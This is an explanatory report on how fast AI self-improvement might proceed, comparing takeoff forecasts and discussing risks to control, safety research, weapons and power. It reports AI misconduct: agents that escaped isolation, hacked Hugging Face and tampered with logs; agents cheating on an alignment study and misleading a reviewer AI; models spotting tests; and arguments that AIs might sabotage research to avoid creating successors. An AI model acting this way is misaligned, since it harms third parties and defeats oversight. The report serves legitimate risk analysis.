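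The test could also mislead if AI improves much faster than society puts it to use. Suppose AI went from human level to far beyond it in one year, but businesses and governments took ten years to make full use of it. Economic growth might then rise from 3% to 10%, 20% and 40% over several years, so the economy would double over four years well before it doubled in one. The rise would count as slow under Christiano's test, even though the takeoff was fast and had ended years earlier.

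## How long do forecasters expect it to take?

Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 could still expect the rest of the rise to take twenty years, but most published forecasts give only a date, not a duration. The *AI 2027* scenario comes with a separate document for each. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, only much faster and more cheaply. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that this happens in March 2027 and estimates how long it then takes to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

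Forecasts of length also start and stop at different points, so two forecasts of "takeoff" may cover different stretches of the rise.

### Davidson's two studies

Researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) covers the period between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson first estimated how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) it would take to train an AI that can do all tasks, using the human brain as a guide. He then guessed how much less would be enough for 20% of tasks. In the model, as AI crosses this gap, it automates more of the research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster.

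The length of the transition depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation. If it needs 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years before counting any help from AI. If it needs 100 times as much, the transition takes two. Davidson's median was about three years. But this period is mostly the run-up to takeoff, because it ends when AI can do everything people can. AI Futures Project notes that Davidson never claimed his model handled what comes after well.

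His 2025 study with Houlden for Forethought starts where the earlier model stops, when AI does all AI research. They estimated how much progress better software alone could produce in less than a year, measured in years of total progress at the recent pace. They gave about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

Their result depends mainly on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over, on the returns to research effort, and on how far software is from its limits. The limits matter most for the larger jump. If chips and software together have been bringing a tenfold gain a year, ten years' worth is a factor of ten billion. Software alone could not provide that if it can improve only a millionfold, the low end of Forethought's range. In a discussion of the paper, a co-author accepted that the limit is much more uncertain than they had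 modelled, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

Three years' worth of progress in one year would be an intelligence explosion, but it might still leave AI well short of far superhuman ability, so these odds are not the odds of a fast takeoff.

### A century of work in ten months

Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the rise into three gaps between four kinds of AI. For each gap, they guessed how long people would need to cross it without help from AI or additional chips. They also guessed how much AI would speed up the work at each end of the gap, then ran simulations in which the speed-up rises from one value to the other.

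After the superhuman coder comes the superhuman AI researcher, which is as good as the best human researcher but faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. The next is the superintelligent AI researcher. It is above the best human researcher by twice the distance that separates the best from a typical one. The last is superintelligence. The final column below is a rough calculation from their median figures, assuming that the speed-up rises exponentially across each gap:

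| Gap | Time for people alone (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 3.5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

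So work that would take humans 118 years takes about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median is about a year, partly because their estimates have long upper tails. Of their milestones, the superhuman AI researcher is the closest to the start of takeoff. Their median date for superintelligence is nine months after their median date for that milestone, which would be a fast takeoff.

The interval in the last row is so wide that the median is of little use. If people alone would need 950 years to close that gap instead of 95, the forecast lengthens by about 17 months. If they would need a million years, superintelligence would not arrive for well over a thousand years, even with AI working 2,000 times as fast as people. This is why the forecast's 80% interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

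The first row's figure of about four years is a guess based on three possibilities: a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, a 25% chance that it only needs new training exercises (two years of human work), and a 60% chance of something harder (about five years). AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later explained that it had worked backwards from this first gap to the returns to research effort, and had used the result to estimate some of the longer gaps, which run to decades.

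The speed-ups are also judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, since people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They based their estimate for the next milestone mainly on AI researchers' answers to questions about hypothetical cases.

### The same team's slower model

In December 2025, the team replaced this method with one built around research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The team reasoned that once AI writes all the code, chips for experiments become the bottleneck, so progress depends on how much the laboratory learns from each experiment.

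Whether research taste alone can sustain an acceleration depends on three quantities: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a typical one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the median settings, taste alone can't sustain it, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. Most of the difference comes from the estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the team now bases on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills.

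The doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which can lead to superintelligence even when improvements in taste alone would not.

Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year, and a 43% chance within three. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. Lifland raised the chances to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. The automated coder comes before AI that matches the best researchers, so his odds of a fast takeoff should be at least 30%.

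In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) lowered their probability of very fast takeoffs. Their model used to apply each software improvement immediately, but now a new AI must be trained before the improvement takes effect, which adds the kind of delay between rounds that Ord studied. Halstead thought there might be other delays that nobody had modelled, so in a quarter of his simulations he made the rise from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything take at least six months. That endpoint again falls short of superintelligence.

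### Dates since METR's report

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also uses a simple method to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the excess doubles every 3.5 months, as staff surveys at Anthropic suggest, the date is late 2027. If AI made coding only 4% faster in August, as in METR's second trial, the date is 2030.

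After METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

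Their revision depends heavily on METR's central estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times.

The new date doesn't by itself change how long the acceleration is expected to take, but the two may be linked. In the December model, about 17% of all simulations accelerated at least as steeply as *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. In the model, fast improvement before full automation tends to go with fast improvement afterwards. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this was right, because a later start would leave companies with far more chips when the acceleration began.

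Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition is doubtful, because on METR's figures the feedback is only about a quarter as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little less than even and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in that community still think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

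The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without people at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. He gave this estimate before METR's report.

Chan and colleagues describe a more limited milestone. They note that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that if this trend continues, AI will be able to complete tasks several months long by mid-2028. The trend could slow somewhat and still reach that milestone. Starting from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, doubling every three months would bring the length to about four working years by mid-2028, and doubling every four months would bring it to ten months. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, it would reach only about six weeks. AI would still fail at half of these tasks, and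 the 16-hour starting point is uncertain.

### Surveys and their questions

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

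The panel's definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so the date depends on the last occupation in which this happens. If AI overtook good programmers in 2027 but did not overtake good psychotherapists until 2050, the date would be 2050. A superhuman AI researcher has to surpass humans in only one occupation. Kokotajlo and a typical panel member could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2027 and still give dates more than twenty years apart, although the panel probably also expects slower progress.

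In 2023, AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when two milestones would become feasible, regardless of how quickly anyone would adopt the technology. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", was 2047. The median date for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116.

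An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. AI Futures Project adds that answers to this survey also changed a lot depending on whether people gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. It thinks most respondents had not thought much about the question. Their dates are weak evidence about when AI will be able to do any particular thing, though they show that researchers disagreed widely.

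In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how long it would take to get from human-level AI to AI "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer was a 60% chance within thirty years. A takeoff of a decade or more was a common expectation among these researchers.

The forecasts measure these different things:

| Forecast | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Length, from AI that can do 20% of tasks to 100% | About 3 years |
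| Forethought (2025) | Progress within a year, after full automation of AI research | 60% for more than 3 years' worth |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) | Length, from superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Lifland, in AI Futures Project (2025) | Length, from automated coder to superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| AI Impacts (2022) | Length, from human-level AI to vastly better | 60% within 30 years |
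| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Date of a superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Clark (2026) | Date of a successor built without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | Date of AI completing months-long research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Cotra (2026) | Date of superintelligence, if acceleration compounds | Within a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | Date of AI better than good professionals at all desk work | 2050 |
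| AI Impacts (2023) | Date of AI better at every task, or every occupation | 2047 or 2116 |

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts based on computing power have often beaten general expert opinion, though not always. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, but he later changed this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds by 2028 since 2001. Neither date has arrived, but both look far more reasonable now than they did then. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. Davidson's 2023 model gave 2040, and with newer data on compute and software it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

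Broad surveys have also moved toward earlier dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts survey's median date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The forecasters at AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, have been wrong in both directions. In December 2025 their new model put full coding automation three to five years later than their old one, mostly because they had found flaws in the old model. It ignored diminishing returns, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Lifland's median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at coding faster than they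 expected. By November they all expected AI to reach a harder milestone in 2027. One of their December corrections had reduced AI's early effect on research, but METR's central estimate of that effect is now ahead of even the original scenario.

They also grade the scenario itself, and in August they judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Its section on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", was close to what happened, but they know of no sign that China has merged its AI projects into one, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

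Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had a similar experience. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls that he had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, including AI that could complete eight-hour tasks by August. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than before. thezvi reports that for 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

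Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters are still too optimistic about AI's progress on real work. He compares their curves with data from inside OpenAI on the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. His data come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures. METR's doubling, however, comes from Anthropic and covers well-specified tasks. Both could be right, in which case forecasts based on benchmarks would predict the full automation of research too early.

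These successes and failures don't test forecasts of takeoff length, because takeoff has probably not begun. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he trusted his team's model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He expected little new evidence about takeoff speed within a year. He also thought that disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more than the values people put into the models.

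## How does speed affect the chance of losing control of AI?

A ten-month takeoff and a ten-year takeoff might produce much the same series of AI systems. In the ten-month takeoff, people would have only a few weeks to find out whether each system is aligned before a better one replaced it. An aligned system pursues the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking.

### Less time with each system

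Some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose a developer needs three months to test a model, find a serious flaw and fix it. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the developer's newest software will be about 1.6 times as efficient as the tested version when the fix is ready. If progress is ten times as fast, it will be about 100 times as efficient, and the fix may no longer work on it.

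Outside checks already lag behind AI development. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 assessed the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR published its review of that assessment in May, when Anthropic already had the more capable Mythos Preview.

Even simple failures can go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping build biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. This was a failure to guard against misuse, and nobody lost control of a model. But in the 17-month acceleration calculated earlier, software becomes more than eight times as efficient in eleven months, so a similar mistake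 could carry over into far more capable systems before anyone found it.

People would also be worse at checking the AI's work. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. An engineer who has only approved an AI's code for a year may miss a strange change that someone who writes training code every day might spot. Reviewers also have more to check. If Anthropic had kept the same number of reviewers while its engineers merged eight times as much code, each change would have received an eighth as much attention.

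AI can do some of the reviewing, but Chan and colleagues say that using it reliably for oversight is still an unsolved problem, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. METR's *Notes* report that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, which makes good behaviour on alignment tests less reassuring.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity evaluations, supposedly isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The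 attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July.

Large numbers of today's AI agents can go beyond their tasks and get past the barriers around them, and their developer may take days to find out. At today's pace, AI improves little during a week's delay. If progress were ten times as fast, AI would improve in that week as much as it now does in ten weeks.

The incident is much weaker evidence about what superhuman systems would do. The agents were already working on hacking tasks, so the surprise was whom they attacked. METR investigated and thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them, which is very different from seeking lasting power. People were also able to reconstruct what had happened despite the tampering. A more capable system might hide its tracks better, or better training might keep it within its task, and we can't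 tell from one incident which to expect.

### Errors that pass to the next system

In a human-assisted loop, people could hand over safety work to AI step by step. Today's AI helps researchers judge whether its successor is safe, the successor helps judge the one after, and people do less each time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), argues that this plan could fail even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work, because researchers could be confidently wrong about a system's safety.

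Their argument starts from the difference between testing how capable an AI is and testing whether it is safe. A developer can run a benchmark to see whether a training method makes AI more capable, but can't safely find out whether a very capable AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict what the very capable AI would do. People are often bad at such judgements, and an AI trained to produce work that people approve of will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

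Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if all three rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and the tests are useless, the chance of missing the model is at least fifty times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden links between errors to be more common in AI-generated research, since the AIs doing the research share their training.

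In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but AI researchers might not discover a mistake until a company deploys a dangerous system. That system might also be training the next one, and Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

A slow takeoff might involve just as many handovers as a fast one. If each handover has a 2% chance of letting a serious flaw through, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 18%, whether they take ten months or ten years. Extra time reduces this risk only if people use it to make each handover safer, for example by testing for longer or by watching how a system behaves in ordinary use before letting it build another.

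### Can safety research keep up?

The AI that speeds up the self-improvement loop can also speed up safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for this so far. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures in small language models, including deception, seeking power, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

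For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its scores on several benchmarks and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability were rejected. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

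Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The scoring was also harsh on untested ideas, because a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark. So the study shows that agents can search through fixes cheaply (for about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher), but not that they have better ideas than people. This still matters, because this kind of search takes up a lot of researchers' time.

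In a smaller experiment, closer to the handovers that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit.

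Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In most of these the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but a few agents tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

All ten failures already had benchmarks. A failure that first appears in a more capable system would leave the agents with no benchmark to improve against. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so the agents could not make hundreds of half-hour attempts to fix them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

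Safety research keeps pace if people and current AI systems can find and fix the dangerous flaws in the next system, and can tell that they have succeeded, before that system takes over the work. This depends partly on how much time they have. Suppose a new model arrives every 26 weeks, and making it safe takes 20 weeks of research and 4 weeks of watching it work. The safety work then finishes with two weeks to spare. If AI makes all the research ten times as fast, a new model arrives every 2.6 weeks, but the safety work takes 6 weeks because watching the model still takes 4.

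A developer could wait for the safety work to finish if competition allowed it. Slow training runs would force the developer to wait. If a run still took 12 weeks, the 6 weeks of safety work would easily fit within it.

But keeping up also depends on the gap in capability between one system and the next, which long runs at a fast pace would widen. Bowkis and colleagues say the hope behind automated alignment is that this gap stays small enough for the older system to do the necessary research. In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was 2 points on Epoch's index, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. At ten times that rate, a 12-week run would add about 32 points, nearly twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has shown that an AI can reliably align a successor that far ahead of it.

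### Would AI refuse to improve itself?

The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks the loop might stop by itself. In a paper first drafted in 2023, Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable successor threatens an AI for the same reasons that it threatens people. (He treats words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system acts.)

Salib argues that an AI may struggle to give its successor its own goals, because its real goals may differ from the ones its developers trained it towards. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a world where keys were scarce. When moved to a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need. An AI like this could give a successor the goal its developers intended, but the successor might learn a different one. To pass on its real goals, the AI would first have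 to find them in its billions of parameters, which nobody yet knows how to do.

The outcome then depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which AI gains the abilities | What Salib expects |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk, improve itself, align successors | It waits until it can align successors |
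| Recognise the risk, align successors, improve itself | It waits until it can do both |
| Improve itself, recognise the risk, align successors | It improves for a while, then stops until it can align successors |
| Improve itself, align successors, recognise the risk | It improves without stopping |
| Align successors, then the other two in either order | It improves as soon as it can |

Salib considers the order in the top row by far the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than improving AI, the AI wouldn't stop improving itself, but people would probably solve alignment soon too, since they can already improve AI.

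*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal, though perhaps not in ways people would like. An AI could also choose improvements that carry less risk to its goals, such as better tools or faster chips. Salib thinks even much greater speed might change an AI's priorities, but this is less convincing than his argument about training a new model.

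A bigger problem for Salib's prediction is that people control the self-improvement process. Claude already writes most of the code for its successors because Anthropic tells it to. Even if 99 out of 100 models refused, the company could retrain them or use the one that didn't. Salib accepts that people might push AI to superhuman levels themselves, but he suggests that AI systems might prevent this by secretly damaging the research, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs. If people couldn't stop them, people would already have lost some control. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect a plateau while people are in charge. It gives a better reason to worry about automated alignment, because an AI with its own goals would have a motive to align its successor with those goals instead of ours.

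### Danger without a takeoff

The online discussion *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* begins with the argument that an AI about as able as a person could destroy humanity before it improved itself much. It could run many fast copies of itself, which would cooperate unusually well because they would share the same goals. Running the copies might take much less compute than training a smarter successor, so an AI that escaped its developer's control might find enough chips to run them.

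Commenters object that a huge number of fast, perfectly coordinated copies is no longer human-level AI in any useful sense. They add that the first such systems might run more slowly than people, or be less inclined to make long-term plans. The objection about speed is less reassuring given the estimate that a leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, although that estimate assumes expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. But the copies would run on the developer's chips, so their number would matter much less if people noticed the danger and could still switch the chips off. A slower self-improvement loop gives developers more time to learn how to contain human-level systems before superhuman ones arrive, though it doesn't remove the danger.

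### Losing influence slowly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without AI escaping, attacking or suddenly becoming more capable. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need people to work and to spend their wages, and governments need them to pay taxes. If AI replaces people in these roles, much of the pressure to look after them disappears, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

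People could lose control of AI without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster. As jobs disappear, people have less money to spend and so less influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that pay those taxes can lobby against protecting human jobs. People might even grow richer for some time while losing influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

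This would become a loss of control in the sense used here only once people could no longer correct the systems harming them. The economic part of the argument is fairly strong if AI can do almost all work more cheaply, because wages are most people's main income. The political part is less certain. Governments look after pensioners even though they don't work, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that today's governments still depend on the workers who will one day be pensioners. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people for important work, people would keep some of their leverage.

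A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice the change and to vote or strike while their work still matters. They may still not act, because each step may look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. One possible warning sign is the share of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues report that in the United States this share has stayed around 60% for over a century, so a long fall would be visible in ordinary economic statistics well before the share approached zero.

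## How does speed affect weapons, war and the concentration of power?

Even if people never lose control of AI, they could use it to invent weapons, win wars or seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress, including dangerous inventions, in ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

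### A century of progress in ten years

Their calculation uses the same growth equation as the models of AI research, but A now stands for the technology of the whole economy and E for all research effort. They take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues. These values make r only about 0.31, so technology as a whole would not accelerate by feeding on itself. It speeds up only if research effort keeps growing, and AI would have to supply that growth. The required amount works out like this:

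1. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year. Technology has improved at 0.75/2.4 of that rate, or 1.25% a year, which makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive over a century.
2. Fitting the same gain into a decade takes about 12.5% a year, ten times the usual pace.
3. At λ = 0.75, making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the research effort.
4. Ideas would then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort would have to grow by 40% a year just to keep up the pace. Over ten years that is a further factor of 29.
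5. The total is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620 times today's research effort.

Effort would build up gradually instead of jumping at the start, so the true requirement is a little higher, about one doubling every year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could easily supply this. In their conservative scenario, AI's total research effort first matches humanity's, then grows fivefold a year for a decade, making it about ten million times larger. Under the equation, that produces more than 300 years of progress. The scenario includes no self-sustaining software loop and no growth in training runs, so the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. It does assume that the computing power for running AI keeps doubling every year, a thousandfold increase over the decade.

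### Laboratories and factories

The calculation so far counts only thinking, but research also needs equipment, materials and manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this by giving thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs 30%, since labour makes up roughly 70% of American research spending. If physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. They round this up to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

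This correction is mild because it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. The same assumption was central to the dispute over compute for experiments. If thinking and equipment are much poorer substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.5, with the same weights), even unlimited thinking raises research effort only 3.3 times. Progress is then about 2.5 times as fast, so a century's worth of progress takes at least forty years.

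Progress also slows because some experiments can't start until others finish. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model, based on a point from Trammell, in which the benefit of adding researchers shrinks much faster. Ten million times the research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

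They still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most useful experiments, and in some fields simulations could replace experiments. They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if medicine stood still. But average progress is a poor guide to progress in weapons, since a century of progress in mathematics would not give anyone a missile shield.

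Someone also has to manufacture each invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build. In their example, a group of automated factories can build the same number of new factories in two years. If three-quarters of the factories are used this way, the total doubles about every two and a half years. New software could therefore spread as soon as it was written, while weapons that need new industries would come years after their designs. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and getting regulatory approval all take time.

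### When defence is slower than attack

Suppose, with made-up numbers, a new kind of weapon appears every ten years, and a defence takes two years to invent and three to build and distribute. The world is then exposed half the time. If AI makes inventing, building and distributing all ten times as fast, the world is still exposed half the time. But if AI speeds up only the inventing, a new weapon appears every year and each defence takes 3.2 years, so about three weapons have no defence at any moment.

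Biology could follow this second pattern. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to make and distribute a vaccine and give it to each person. Approval also takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. Some protections work against many diseases, such as stocks of protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens. People could have these ready before a threat appeared if they started early.

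In cyber security, attack and defence could speed up together. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help repair it, and the supplier can send the repair to millions of computers at once. But organisations are often slow to install repairs, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital that tests every update for two months is safe if attackers need three months to exploit a new flaw. If AI cuts that time to a day, the hospital is exposed for nearly two months, even if AI wrote the repair in a minute.

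Attack may also have the advantage with small drones, since MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. One insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fill a single large aircraft hangar. (MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the drones would fit easily, but they halve the volume of each drone by mistake.) However, someone would first have to manufacture billions of working drones, which would be harder than storing them.

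Nuclear arsenals also depend on material and factories, so a fast takeoff in software would not multiply them right away. But a much larger industrial base could make possible another increase like the one between 1925 and the 1980s, when the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold.

### Does AI already help people make biological weapons?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

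The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

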